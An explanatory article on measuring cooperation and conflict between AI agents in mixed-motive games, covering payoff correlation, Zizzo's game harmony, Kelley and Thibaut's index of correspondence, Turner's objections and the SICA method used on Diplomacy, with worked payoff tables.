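# Measuring cooperation and conflict between AI agents in mixed-motive games

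## What there is to measure when agents' interests partly agree

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests are neither identical nor wholly opposed. For example, a buyer and a seller haggling over a used car both gain if they reach a deal, but every extra pound on the price moves a pound from the buyer to the seller. Most interactions between AI agents that act for different people will be games of this sort. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect this even when agents serve their users faithfully, since the users' own interests partly clash. To tell whether such agents cooperate or fight, researchers often start from the agents' payoffs, particularly the correlation between them. How to interpret these measurements depends on what the researchers set out to measure, since "cooperation" can mean several things.

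A *player*, or agent, is anything that chooses between actions. Its *payoff*, or *utility*, is the number it receives for an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. In the simplest games, two players each choose once without seeing the other's choice, and a table lists both payoffs for every combination of choices.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games along a range, by how far different players' payoffs rise and fall together. At one end is pure common interest, where anything that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. The simplest case is the common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff. At the other end is pure conflict, where one player's gain always comes with another's loss. The simplest case is the two-player constant-sum game, such as chess, in which the two payoffs add up to the same total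 in every outcome. Mixed-motive games are all the games between these two ends.

Most kinds of game fall between pure conflict and pure common interest. If we consider only how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two actions each, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because some pair can nearly always gain by combining, if only against the third. These comparisons cover kinds of game, not how often each kind occurs. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is also rare in the real world, but they do not measure this.

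Two agents can want the same thing without being at the common-interest end. Hammond and colleagues distinguish *identical* preferences from merely *symmetric* ones. Two runners who both want the only gold medal have symmetric preferences but opposed interests. Members of a relay team have identical preferences because they win or lose together.

### Three games for later use

Three small games recur in the literature on cooperation. In each, both players choose between two actions, called "cooperate" and "defect". The first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

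| Game | Both cooperate | Only the first cooperates | Only the second cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Stag Hunt | (4, 4) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Chicken | (3, 3) | (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. In the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag together is best for both, so neither is tempted to defect against a cooperator. But a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, while foraging brings in a safe 3. In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and "cooperate" means to swerve. Each driver does best by holding course while the other swerves, but if neither swerves,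 both get the worst payoff in the table.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the conditions that make such a table a *social dilemma*. R is the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. R must exceed both P and S, and 2R must exceed T + S, so that steady mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator has a higher payoff than cooperating (T > R), and fear means that defecting protects against a defector (P > S). All three tables meet these conditions. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, Chicken only greed, and the Stag Hunt only fear. In some versions of the Stag Hunt, foraging has a higher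 payoff when the other player hunts than when both forage. The definition in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) allows the two payoffs to be equal, as they are here.

### Games that last more than one move

Most AI agents act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. The standard model for this is the *stochastic game*, or Markov game, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists among the most common frameworks in the field. At every turn the game is in some *state*, such as a position on a board. Each player picks an action and collects a reward, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and everyone's actions. A player's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A payoff table is the special case with only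 one state.

A single reward no longer tells how well a player is doing, since a costly move now may pay off ten turns later. The *value function* covers the rest. For player i, starting from state s, it is the expected sum of all its future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

Vᵢ(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the player's rewards on each turn, the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the outcomes that chance and the players' policies could produce. Because this average depends on every player's policy, a change in one agent's policy may change the values of all the others.

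Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, define the utility of an outcome as the immediate reward plus the value of the next state multiplied by a discount factor, γ. With a reward of 2, a γ of 0.9 and a next state worth 10, the utility is 11. They tested their methods on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game too large for anyone to compute the value of a state exactly, so a neural network estimates it. "Payoff" in this kind of work is therefore partly a forecast, and errors in the forecast carry over to any measure built on it.

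Longer games also make it harder to say what counts as cooperating. In a payoff table, cooperating is one of two moves. Leibo and colleagues argue that in games with many moves, cooperativeness is a property of policies and usually a matter of degree. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits put the other agent out of play for a while. Firing earns nothing itself, but the shooter can then collect all the apples until the other agent returns. They measured aggression by how often agents fired, and found that agents trained where apples were scarce fired a great deal, and more than agents trained where apples were plentiful.

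They then matched aggressive and peaceful policies against each other and entered the long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. The table for Gathering was a Prisoner's Dilemma, and so was the table for Wolfpack, a second game in which two agents hunt prey and both collect a reward if they are close together at the capture. Yet changes to the set-up that encouraged cooperation in Gathering discouraged it in Wolfpack, so a summary of payoffs can leave out what makes cooperation emerge.

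### Three questions under one word

Calling two agents cooperative can mean three things. It can mean that their interests agree, which is a property of the game and can be read off the payoff table before the first move. It can mean that their conduct helps each other, which is a property of the policies in play. Or it can mean that an agent cares about the other's payoffs, which is a disposition and concerns how the agent would choose across a range of situations, including ones that never came up.

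The answers can differ widely in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that both defect have interests that partly agree, since both prefer (3, 3) to (1, 1), but their conduct is still harmful because either could have raised the other's payoff from 1 to 5 by cooperating. Cooperating in this game always raises the other player's payoff, by 3 points if the other cooperates and by 4 if it defects, and always lowers the cooperator's own payoff, by 2 points and 1 point respectively.

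Helpful conduct is still poor evidence of concern for the other agent. When two agents meet repeatedly, an entirely selfish one may cooperate because it expects the other to punish defection. An agent may also cooperate without understanding the game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that if a current language model is not very good at pursuing a goal, its "cooperation" need not reflect any strategic intention, and reading it as a sign of safety gives false reassurance.

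An agent can also care about the other player's payoff and still defect. Suppose it values each point the other player gets at half a point of its own. Against a cooperator, it rates cooperation at 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and defection at 5 + 0 = 5, so it defects and leaves the other player with nothing. An observer who saw only this match would call the agent selfish. Against a defector, however, it rates cooperation at 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 and defection at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it cooperates.

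The foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, asks applicants in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism. An agent that cooperates in every Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to exploit, and few people would deploy it. The foundation wants agents that achieve mutual benefit even when exploiters are present. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* accordingly lists altruism as one of many properties, alongside others such as keeping commitments and predicting what others will do.

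Agents can also behave unhelpfully when their interests coincide completely. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull over to the left). Both copies had the same aim, to clear a path, so nothing in the payoffs would have predicted failure. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

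Some definitions depend only on the outcome, not on conduct or motive. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection qualifies. The outcome (0, 5), in which one player takes everything, does not, because every other outcome would give the exploiter less. The definition is therefore a sensible way to identify waste, but it doesn't detect exploitation.

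A definition of an agent's cooperativeness has to cover more than one match. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a protocol for testing language-model agents in simulated social settings. The paper defines an agent's cooperative intelligence by how well it achieves mutual gains with many different partners in many different environments. The protocol includes only settings in which an agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain that arise. It scores what the agent achieves, so a selfish agent that recognizes a good bargain can still score well.

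### Covariance and correlation

*Covariance* is the simplest measure of whether two payoffs move together. Take a set of outcomes, each with a probability. For each outcome, note how far the first player's payoff lies above or below that player's average, do the same for the second player, and multiply the two differences. The product is positive when both players do better than usual or both do worse, and negative when one does better and the other worse. The covariance is the average of these products:

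Cov(X, Y) = Σ p · (x − x̄) · (y − ȳ)

X and Y are the two players' payoffs, x and y are their values in a given outcome, p is that outcome's probability, and x̄ and ȳ are the average payoffs. The sum runs over all outcomes.

*Pearson correlation* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, where a standard deviation (sd) is the square root of a payoff's average squared distance from its own mean:

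r(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y) / ( sd(X) · sd(Y) )

The division keeps the result between −1 and +1. Suppose three equally likely outcomes give the first player payoffs of 0, 2 and 4 and the second player payoffs of 1, 1 and 4. Each player's average is 2. Multiplying the two players' differences from that average gives 2, 0 and 4 for the three outcomes, and the mean of these products, the covariance, is 2. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations, about 1.63 and 1.41, gives a correlation of about 0.87.

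A correlation of +1 means that one player's payoff is an increasing linear function of the other's, as in every common-payoff game. A correlation of −1 means that one is a decreasing linear function of the other, as in every two-player constant-sum game. A correlation of 0 means that the payoffs have no linear trend, though they may still depend on each other nonlinearly. If either player's payoff never varies, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

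The correlation between two agents' payoffs depends on how likely each outcome is, as well as on the payoffs themselves. If the agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma always choose the same action, only (3, 3) and (1, 1) can occur, and the correlation is +1 as long as both do. If they always choose opposite actions, and each agent is sometimes the one who defects, the correlation is −1, even though the payoff table is the same. A payoff correlation is therefore meaningful only when we know which outcomes it covers and how likely each is.

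### Rescaling the payoffs

Multiplying all of a player's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the player's preferences, including its preferences between gambles. It is like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Two players' preferences also don't provide a common unit for comparing their utilities. One designer may reward an agent with 1 per apple and another with 100, and a measure of cooperation that changed for that reason would partly measure the designers' choice of scale.

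Covariance fails this test because multiplying the second player's payoffs by ten also multiplies the covariance by ten. The correlation does not change, because the second player's standard deviation also grows tenfold and the two factors cancel. Adding a constant to either player's payoffs changes neither the covariance nor the correlation.

Total payoff is a poor measure here because rescaling one player's payoffs can change which outcome has the highest total, even though no preference has changed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four totals are 6, 5, 5 and 2, so mutual cooperation looks best for the pair. If the second player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, the outcomes become (3, 30), (0, 50), (5, 0) and (1, 10), and the highest total, 50, belongs to the outcome in which the second player exploits the first. The conditions for a social dilemma are more robust to rescaling if they are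 written separately for each player, because they then compare a player's payoffs only with that same player's other payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes them this way for games in which the players' payoffs differ.

The correlation does not measure how much each agent has at stake. It can be the same whether the second player stands to gain or lose a fortune or a penny. In one of their methods, Orner and colleagues deliberately rescale utilities when the raw values are hard to interpret, subtracting each agent's average utility and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the figures easier to compare, but it also makes an agent with almost nothing at stake look like one with everything at stake. Judging whether one agent's harm outweighs another's gain requires an exchange rate between their utilities, which has to come from outside the game.

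The correlation depends on the spacing between payoffs as well as their order, so it stays the same only under linear changes of scale. Many definitions in game theory use less information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game, in its simplest form, by the order T > R > P > S alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a Stag Hunt with the payoffs (2, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which rank the outcomes for each player exactly as in the Stag Hunt above. Yet when all four cells are equally likely, the correlation is 0.5 for these payoffs and 0 for those in the table above. If a researcher chose payoffs only to get the order right, the correlation partly reflects an arbitrary choice of numbers.

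## Payoff correlation as a measure of conflict in the game itself

To compute a payoff correlation, a researcher has to choose a set of outcomes and how to weight them. The simplest choice is to weight every cell of the payoff table equally. The economist Daniel Zizzo named the resulting correlation *game harmony*. He introduced it in *Game Harmony* (2000) and worked out its properties for two players in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (2004). The calculation uses only the payoff table, so game harmony describes the players' interests, not their conduct or motives.

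For two players, game harmony (G) is the Pearson correlation between their payoffs, with each cell of the payoff matrix given the same probability. For more players, Zizzo averages the correlations of all pairs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's four possible payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1, with an average of 2.25. When both cooperate, each player is 0.75 above average, and the product of the two differences is 0.56. When both defect, each is 1.25 below average, and the product is 1.56. In each of the two cells where one exploits the other, one player is 2.75 above average and the other 2.25 below, for a product of −6.19. The four products add up to −10.25, and each player's squared differences add up to 14.75. The equal probabilities cancel, so G is −10.25 / 14.75, or about −0.69.

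The same calculation gives 0 for the Stag Hunt and 0.10 for Chicken. By this measure, the Prisoner's Dilemma is much closer to chess than to a common-payoff game, while the Stag Hunt and Chicken are about halfway between them.

Like any Pearson correlation, harmony ranges from −1 to +1. Two-player constant-sum games score −1. Zizzo's example of +1 is two drivers who approach each other and must both keep left or both keep right. A game can score +1 even if one player does better than the other. In one of Zizzo's tables, the cells are (4, 2), (1, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The first player always gets twice as much as the second, so their payoffs are perfectly correlated and they rank the outcomes the same way.

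### How the table is written down

Rescaling either player's payoffs or copying the whole table several times leaves game harmony unchanged, but copying a single action changes it. Suppose each forager in the Stag Hunt can gather either berries or mushrooms, with the same payoffs either way. The table now has nine cells instead of four, both players forage in four of them, and harmony drops from 0 to −0.11. If the table instead lists two equivalent ways of hunting, harmony rises to 0.16. The players face the same decision in all three versions, but the sign of the measure depends on how finely the table divides the actions.

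Zizzo's remedy is to merge equivalent actions before calculating the correlation. This works for exact copies, but if mushrooms are worth a hundredth of a point more than berries, the two actions are no longer equivalent, so they aren't merged and the distortion remains almost as large.

Zizzo (2000) also offers a version that uses *Spearman correlation*, which replaces each payoff with its rank among that player's payoffs. This removes the dependence on the spacing between payoffs, so two Stag Hunts that order the outcomes in the same way get the same score. The rank version gives −0.8 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.5 for the Stag Hunt and 0.2 for Chicken. The drawback is that every Prisoner's Dilemma scores −0.8, regardless of how much better mutual cooperation is for the players than mutual defection.

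The same note also gives a different kind of measure, taken from statistics on income inequality. It divides each payoff by that player's total over all cells, measures the inequality between the players within each cell, and averages over the cells. A higher score means less harmony. With the Gini index, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt both score 0.5. Adding one point to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers its score to 0.36, although the players' preferences haven't changed. In his later paper, Zizzo still uses the Pearson correlation as the simplest measure.

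### Why the Stag Hunt scores zero

A payoff correlation of zero is strange for the Stag Hunt, because both players like hunting together best. *Games as frames* (Ockenfels and Schier, 2019) describes stag hunts as games that align the players' interests.

The average payoff is 2.5. When both players hunt, each gets 1.5 more than average, and when both forage, each gets 0.5 more, so the products of their deviations are 2.25 and 0.25. When only one hunts, the hunter gets 2.5 less than average and the forager gets 0.5 more, so the product is −1.25. This happens in two cells, so the four products sum to zero.

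That zero depends on the numbers in the table. Let each hunter's share of the stag be worth a, let foraging be worth f whatever the other player does, and let a lone hunter get nothing. Then

G = a(3a − 4f) / (3a² − 4af + 4f²)

When foraging is worth almost nothing, harmony is close to +1. It falls as f rises, reaching zero when f is three quarters of a, as in the table here (a = 4, f = 3), and approaching −1/3 as f approaches a. In all of these games, hunting together is best for both players, and the only reason to forage is the fear of hunting alone. Harmony therefore varies a great deal among games with the same strategic problem. Its fall does reflect the fact that hunting becomes a worse gamble as f rises, but "conflict of interest" is a poor description of that change.

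### The index of correspondence

An older measure from psychology helps to explain what the correlation counts as conflict. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut published their *index of correspondence* in 1978 as part of a theory of how people in close relationships affect each other. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, sets out the index with an example about cleaning a shared apartment. Each partner rates four possible events. The first number is his rating and the second is hers:

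| | She cleans | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| He cleans | (3, 5) | (−6, 3) |
| He does not | (8, 2) | (−1, −5) |

He would most like her to clean alone, while she would most like them to clean together. Kelley and Thibaut split each partner's ratings into the average effect of that partner's own choice, the average effect of the other's choice, and the effect of making the same choice or different ones. They multiply the effect of each on one partner by its effect on the other, add up the products, double the sum, and divide by the sum of all the squared effects. For a two-by-two table with equally weighted cells, this is the same as

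IC = 2 · Cov(X, Y) / ( Var(X) + Var(Y) )

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the covariance is 3.25 and the variances are 26.5 and about 14.2, so the index is 0.16.

Borden remarks that the index resembles a Pearson correlation. The two are equal when both players' payoffs have the same variance, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. Otherwise the index is closer to zero, unless both are zero. The difference is small for the couple, whose Pearson correlation is 0.17, but it becomes large when the players' payoffs are on different scales. For example, multiplying the second player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten leaves the correlation at −0.69 but moves the index to −0.14. The index therefore requires a common unit for both players' payoffs, and satisfaction ratings on a shared scale are a rough attempt at one.

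Kelley and Thibaut also distinguished between the ratings people would give out of self-interest and the ratings they act on after considering their partner. In Borden's illustration, the same formula gives an index of 0.16 for the first set of ratings and 0.61 for the second, which includes the partners' concern for each other. Any payoff correlation is ambiguous in this way if it is unclear whether the payoffs already include regard for the other player.

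### Common and opposed parts

The index can also be interpreted by splitting the game into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game, which is possible for any two-player game. For each outcome, let A = (X + Y)/2 be the average of the two payoffs and D = (X − Y)/2 be half their difference. The first player's payoff is then A + D and the second player's is A − D. A is the common-payoff game because both players receive it, and D is the zero-sum game because it adds to one player's payoff whatever it subtracts from the other's.

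Their variances are

Var(A) = ( Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2·Cov(X, Y) ) / 4

Var(D) = ( Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y) ) / 4

Subtracting the second from the first leaves Cov(X, Y), and adding them gives half the sum of the players' variances. Dividing the difference by the sum gives the index of correspondence:

IC = ( Var(A) − Var(D) ) / ( Var(A) + Var(D) )

The index is positive when the common part varies more than the opposed part, and negative when it varies less. The Pearson correlation is the same ratio, computed after dividing each player's payoffs by their standard deviation.

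| Game | Variance of the average, A | Variance of half the difference, D | Index and game harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.56 | 3.13 | −0.69 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1.38 | 1.13 | 0.10 |

In the Stag Hunt, the opposed part comes entirely from the two cells in which one player hunts alone. The hunter gets 0 and the forager gets 3, so half the difference is 1.5 in the forager's favor. But the forager doesn't gain from the hunter's loss, because foraging yields 3 whatever the other player does. Abandoning a willing partner lowers a player's payoff from 4 to 3 in the Stag Hunt, whereas it raises it from 3 to 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

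The variance of D is large whenever the players' payoffs are very unequal, even if neither player has a reason to bring about that outcome. A low or negative score can therefore mean either that players are tempted to exploit each other or that failed cooperation hurts one player more. The two problems need different remedies, since assurance that the partner will cooperate would solve a Stag Hunt but not a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

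### Two indices for narrower classes of game

The psychologists Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, who ran a large set of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in the 1960s, used a simpler ratio:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

As before, R and P are the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and T and S are the payoffs to the exploiter and the exploited. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, K lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value should mean more cooperation. For the table here, K = 2/5 = 0.4. Zizzo notes that Rapoport and Chammah's measures apply only to two-by-two Prisoner's Dilemmas, while harmony applies to tables of any size.

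Within its range, however, K contains almost the same information as harmony. The numerator, R − P, is how far the average payoff moves between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The denominator, T − S, is the gap between the players when one exploits the other. These are the common and opposed parts again. If R + P happens to equal T + S, the relation is exact:

G = (K² − 1) / (K² + 1)

For K = 0.4 this gives −0.72. The true harmony is −0.69, because R + P is 4 here and T + S is 5. Zizzo reports that harmony explains about 80 percent of the variance in behavior in Rapoport and Chammah's data. Because the two measures are so closely related, that result is hardly evidence for harmony over the older index, and harmony's advantage has to come from other games.

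The political scientist Robert Axelrod measured conflict of interest in bargaining using a square, with one player's payoff along each axis. Each axis runs from what that player gets if talks fail to the most they could get without leaving the other worse off than if talks failed. Axelrod's measure is the share of the square that no agreement can reach. If a buyer and a seller divide a fixed gain, and each cares only about money, the possible agreements and everything below them fill half the square, so the conflict of interest is 0.5. If one agreement gives both players their maximum payoffs, the conflict of interest is 0.

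If mutual defection in the three tables is treated as the failure of talks, and the players can agree on lotteries between the cells, the conflict of interest is 0.40 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.19 for Chicken and 0 for the Stag Hunt. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also the most conflictual game by harmony, but Chicken is less conflictual than the Stag Hunt. The rankings differ because Axelrod's measure covers only what the players could agree to, and nobody would agree to hunt alone. His measure better captures whether the players want the same thing, but it doesn't reflect the risk that two players who cannot make agreements may both end up foraging.

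### Does harmony predict what people do?

In *Game Harmony as a Predictor of Cooperation in 2 x 2 Games*, Zizzo and Tan (2002) had people play well-known games and compared each game's harmony with how often its players cooperated. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Chicken, a coordination game and three trust games, in which one player can gain by relying on another who may then keep everything. Simple harmony measures explained at least two thirds of the variance in average cooperation across these games.

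Well-known games are an easy test, because many of them are well known for being clear cases of conflict or coordination. Zizzo and Tan therefore added games with randomly chosen payoffs. Zizzo reports that the correlations between harmony and average cooperation ranged from 0.557 to 0.962, depending on the games and on which outcome counted as cooperative. They were above 0.8 for the well-known games and above 0.55 for the random ones. A further test used ten games with three actions per player, eight with random payoffs and two that were enlarged Prisoner's Dilemmas. Those correlations were between 0.579 and 0.627.

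These figures are impressive for a measure that uses only the payoff table, but less so than they first appear. They compare averages for whole games, which removes most of the differences between people. A correlation of 0.6 still leaves almost two thirds of the variance between games unexplained. The sample of ten larger games is also small. If each game counts as one observation, a Pearson correlation must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5 percent level in the usual two-sided test, so the reported significance presumably comes from a one-sided test.

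The fit is also weaker in finer-grained data. *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games* (2003) separates results from Oxford and Frankfurt (Oder) by experiment, country and what the players had learned before. Simple regressions then explain about half the variance in average cooperation, and only where the similarity index, one of the predictors, is a valid measure.

Other experiments are consistent with harmony predicting cooperation, but other explanations fit them equally well. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared four Prisoner's Dilemmas that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, with each participant playing once. As R rose, cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent. Harmony would generally rise too. In the table here, raising R from 3 to 4 takes it from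 −0.69 to −0.47. But raising R also increases the total payoff from cooperating and reduces the temptation to defect, and either could explain the result equally well. The rank version of harmony cannot explain it, because it is −0.8 for all four games.

People can also fail to cooperate when their interests agree. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* revisits experiments that Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues published between 1959 and 1962. Their subjects often chose an action that lowered the opponent's payoff more than their own, even in a game where mutual cooperation was best both for each player and for the pair. (The "Harmony Game" is the name of that game, not of Zizzo's measure.) They may have been trying to beat the opponent rather than score points. If so, the experiment's payoffs were not the ones they cared about, and a correlation computed from those payoffs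 was unlikely to predict what they did.

Earlier experience also matters. In an experiment described in *Game perception and harmony in 3 x 3 games*, varying the harmony of practice games changed how people behaved afterwards. Ockenfels and Schier had people think through either trust games or stag hunts, without telling them any results. Those who had started with trust games expected less cooperation from others in the next game. Zizzo (2003), in *Harmony of Games in Normal Form*, suggests that presenting a game differently may increase cooperation by making the game seem more harmonious. That would explain some of these results, but perceived harmony is not in the payoff table.

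Zizzo offers several reasons why people might cooperate more when harmony is higher. One is that people may remember coordination games in which cooperating was the obvious choice, and treat a harmonious game the same way. Another is *team reasoning*, in which a player asks what the pair should do and then does their own part. Zizzo assumes that people are more likely to reason this way when their interests seem to agree.

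Zizzo also shows that higher harmony resembles greater concern for the other player. Adding a fraction of the other player's payoff to each player's own raises harmony, unless it is already at its limit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a fraction of two thirds, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 + 2 = 5, and exploiting a cooperator gives 5 + 0 = 5. Mutual cooperation is then a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The harmony of the adjusted game is 0.64. Zizzo argues that someone who perceives a game as more harmonious will act as if they were more altruistic.

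All of this evidence and reasoning is about people. An AI agent that has learned only from its own rewards in one game has no experience of more harmonious games, and nothing here suggests that it would reason as part of a team. The link between harmony and cooperation therefore needs to be tested separately for such agents.

### Outcomes nobody would choose

Zizzo and Tan (2011), in *Game harmony*, present payoff correlation's independence from the players' rationality and beliefs as an advantage. In 2021 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, treated its independence from rationality as a defect. He had asked other researchers how to place any two-by-two game on a scale from constant-sum games, where the players are as unaligned as possible, to common-payoff games, where they are fully aligned. When someone suggested payoff correlation, he objected that it is the same for both players,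 does not depend on how rationally they play, and gives every outcome equal weight.

A game from the same discussion illustrates the first two objections:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (5, 0) | (5, 100) |
| Bottom | (0, 100) | (0, 1) |

The first player chooses the row and always does better with Top. The second player can work this out and choose Right, which gives both players their highest payoff in the table. The correlation is almost exactly zero, even though Turner's first reaction was to call the game perfectly aligned, assuming that players take an action that is best for them whatever the other does. A single number for the pair also cannot show that the first player's choice can change the second player's payoff by as much as 100 points, while the second player's choice has no effect on the first player's payoff.

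For the third objection, Turner gave this table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Bottom | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |

The players have identical payoffs except in the bottom-left cell, which looks like part of a zero-sum game. Sensible players would never reach that cell, since Top is always better for the first player and Right is always better for the second. Turner worried that such a cell could control the correlation. It doesn't in his own example, where the correlation is 0.93, but changing the cell to (−10, 10) lowers the correlation to −0.98. Top is still always better for the first player, and a second player who expects Top still chooses Right, so the outcome is still (2, 2). An outcome that two rational players would never reach has moved the measure from almost perfect agreement to almost perfect conflict.

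In 2000, Zizzo had already rejected the obvious fix, which is to drop the outcomes that rational players would avoid and keep only the Nash equilibria. The only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, in which both players get 1. That outcome alone doesn't show that their interests conflict, and the correlation is undefined because neither payoff varies. Restricting the measure to equilibria would also make it depend on whether equilibrium is a reasonable prediction for the game, which is often disputed.

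Zizzo's argument shows that some outcomes matter even though nobody reaches them, but not that all such outcomes matter equally. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma never receive the payoffs (0, 5) and (5, 0), but those payoffs are the reason they defect. In Turner's altered game, the first player avoids Bottom whether they would lose 0.5 points or 10 in the bottom-left cell, so increasing that loss changes the correlation without changing the result. Weighting all cells equally therefore doesn't distinguish payoffs that shape the players' choices from payoffs that could change greatly without affecting them.

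Equal weights also amount to assuming that each player picks an action uniformly at random and independently of the other, which few agents worth studying do.

Some participants in the 2021 discussion accepted a measure that depends only on the game, and one held that the payoff table alone determines how aligned the players are. Turner wanted a measure that also reflected what the players do. Vanessa Kosoy proposed comparing the payoff one player's choice gives the other with the best and worst payoffs that player could have given. A smaller change is to keep the correlation but weight each outcome by how often the agents' policies lead to it. The result then describes these particular agents in this game, so researchers need to know their policies or watch them play.

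## Correlating the utilities agents obtain in simulated play

Orner and colleagues' Shared Interests Correlation Analysis (SICA) weights outcomes by the agents' policies. It is one of several tools they built to explain an AI agent's decisions to a human player. In a game with more than two players, someone choosing a move wants to know which other players are likely allies and which are likely enemies, so SICA gives a separate correlation for each pair of agents.

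The calculation starts from one state of the game, such as the board at the beginning of a turn:

1. Draw an action for every agent from that agent's own policy.
2. Play these actions in a simulator to find the rewards and the next state.
3. For each agent, add the reward to the discounted estimate of what the next state is worth. The sum is the agent's utility in this run.
4. Go back to the starting state and repeat, k times in all. This produces a table with one row per run and one column per agent.
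5. Compute the Pearson correlation between each pair of columns.

Suppose four runs of a game between Austria, Italy and Turkey produce these invented utilities:

| Run | Austria | Italy | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Across the four runs, Austria's utility has a correlation of −0.85 with Italy's and 0.45 with Turkey's, while the correlation between Italy's and Turkey's is −0.38. Italy therefore looks like an enemy to Austria, and Turkey like a friend. Four runs are far too few to trust these results, but the calculation is the same with thousands of runs.

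In SICA, every agent follows its policy, whereas the same team's Strategy-Based Utility Explanation (SBUE) fixes one agent's action and reports the expected utility of all the agents. SICA also draws each agent's action independently of the others', so it captures how one agent would respond to another's move only through the value estimates or through runs that last several turns.

In the pseudocode, each simulated turn adds a row to the table, and each further turn multiplies the utilities by the discount factor γ once more. Pooling these rows can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose two agents receive no rewards and their positions are always worth 10 and 20. With γ = 0.9, the rows are (9, 18), (8.1, 16.2), (7.29, 14.58) and so on. Their correlation is +1, even though nothing in the game has changed. Setting γ to 1 would remove this effect, as would correlating the rows for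 each turn separately.

### The policies set the probabilities

SICA uses the same formula as game harmony, but the agents' policies determine how much each outcome counts. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken show how much difference this makes. Each lasts one move, so an agent's utility is simply its payoff. If both agents cooperate with the same probability, independently of each other, the correlations are:

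| Game | Each cooperates 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.51 | −0.69 | −0.88 |
| Stag Hunt | −0.08 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Chicken | 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

The middle column is game harmony, because agents that cooperate half the time reach all four cells equally often. As the agents cooperate more, the correlation rises in the Stag Hunt and falls in the other two games. Agents that nearly always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually get (3, 3). When they don't, it is usually because one exploits the other, which raises one payoff and lowers the other. Drivers who nearly always hold course in Chicken usually crash, and when one swerves, both do better than usual.

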